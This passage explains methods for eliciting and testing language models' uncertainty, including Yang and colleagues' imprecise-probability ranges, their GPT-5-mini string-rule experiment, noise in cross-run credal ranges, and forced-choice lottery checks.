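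So a model whose credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 could settle on 0.6 while reasoning, and then use that number to answer every later question in the conversation. In another conversation, it could settle on 0.4. This would produce the pattern that Smolin and Wilder found when they compared answers after different reasoning. The same pattern could arise even if the model's credences were exact, if each piece of reasoning brought up different evidence. Their result still shows that consistent answers within one conversation don't prove that the model had an exact credence at the start.

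One can also ask a model for a range. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for the smallest plausible probability of each answer and the largest defensible one. This is meant to separate two reasons for being unsure. England and Wales co-hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, so a model with this information might give each a probability of 0.5 when asked which country was the host. A model with no information about cricket might do the same. With ranges, the first model can give narrow ones around 0.5 and the second can give wide ones.

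To test whether the ranges track what a model knows, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a puzzle in which it had to infer a rule for transforming strings of letters. They made the puzzle more ambiguous by turning random letters into lower case, so that several answers counted as right, and made the rule easier to learn by adding worked examples. They measured imprecision as 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would give an imprecision of 0.2.

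More ambiguity raised the model's ordinary stated uncertainty but barely changed how precise its ranges were. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and gave more precise ranges, but its ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high.

The benefit on real questions depended on the model. Yang and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one. Averaged over three sets of unambiguous questions, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.697 with a single stated confidence to 0.743 with ranges. For GPT-5, it rose only from 0.797 to 0.801.

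They also checked which rule best explained the models' answers on a set containing ambiguous questions. Picking the answer with the highest lower probability fit best. A model that followed the same rule in lottery comparisons would pick the draw whenever its range allowed either choice, so its switch points for rain and no rain would reveal both ends of the range.

Another of their methods takes the lowest and highest probabilities from several runs or several models. *Credal* methods of this kind use a set of distributions to measure uncertainty, as does *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026). But a range across runs of one model can come entirely from noise. If a model has an exact latent credence of 0.80 and its stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.09, five answers will typically span about 0.2, and twenty about 0.3. A real range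 in the model's credence shouldn't keep widening as more answers are collected.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify whether the stated ranges are rational, and that they assume the models understand the prompts. Forced choices could provide a check on the ranges. Suppose a model states a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for rain, but always switches from choosing rain to choosing a lottery draw when the lottery has 78 winning tickets out of 100. If the switch stays at 78 regardless of the order of the options or the wording of the question, the model's choices fit an exact credence better than the range it stated.
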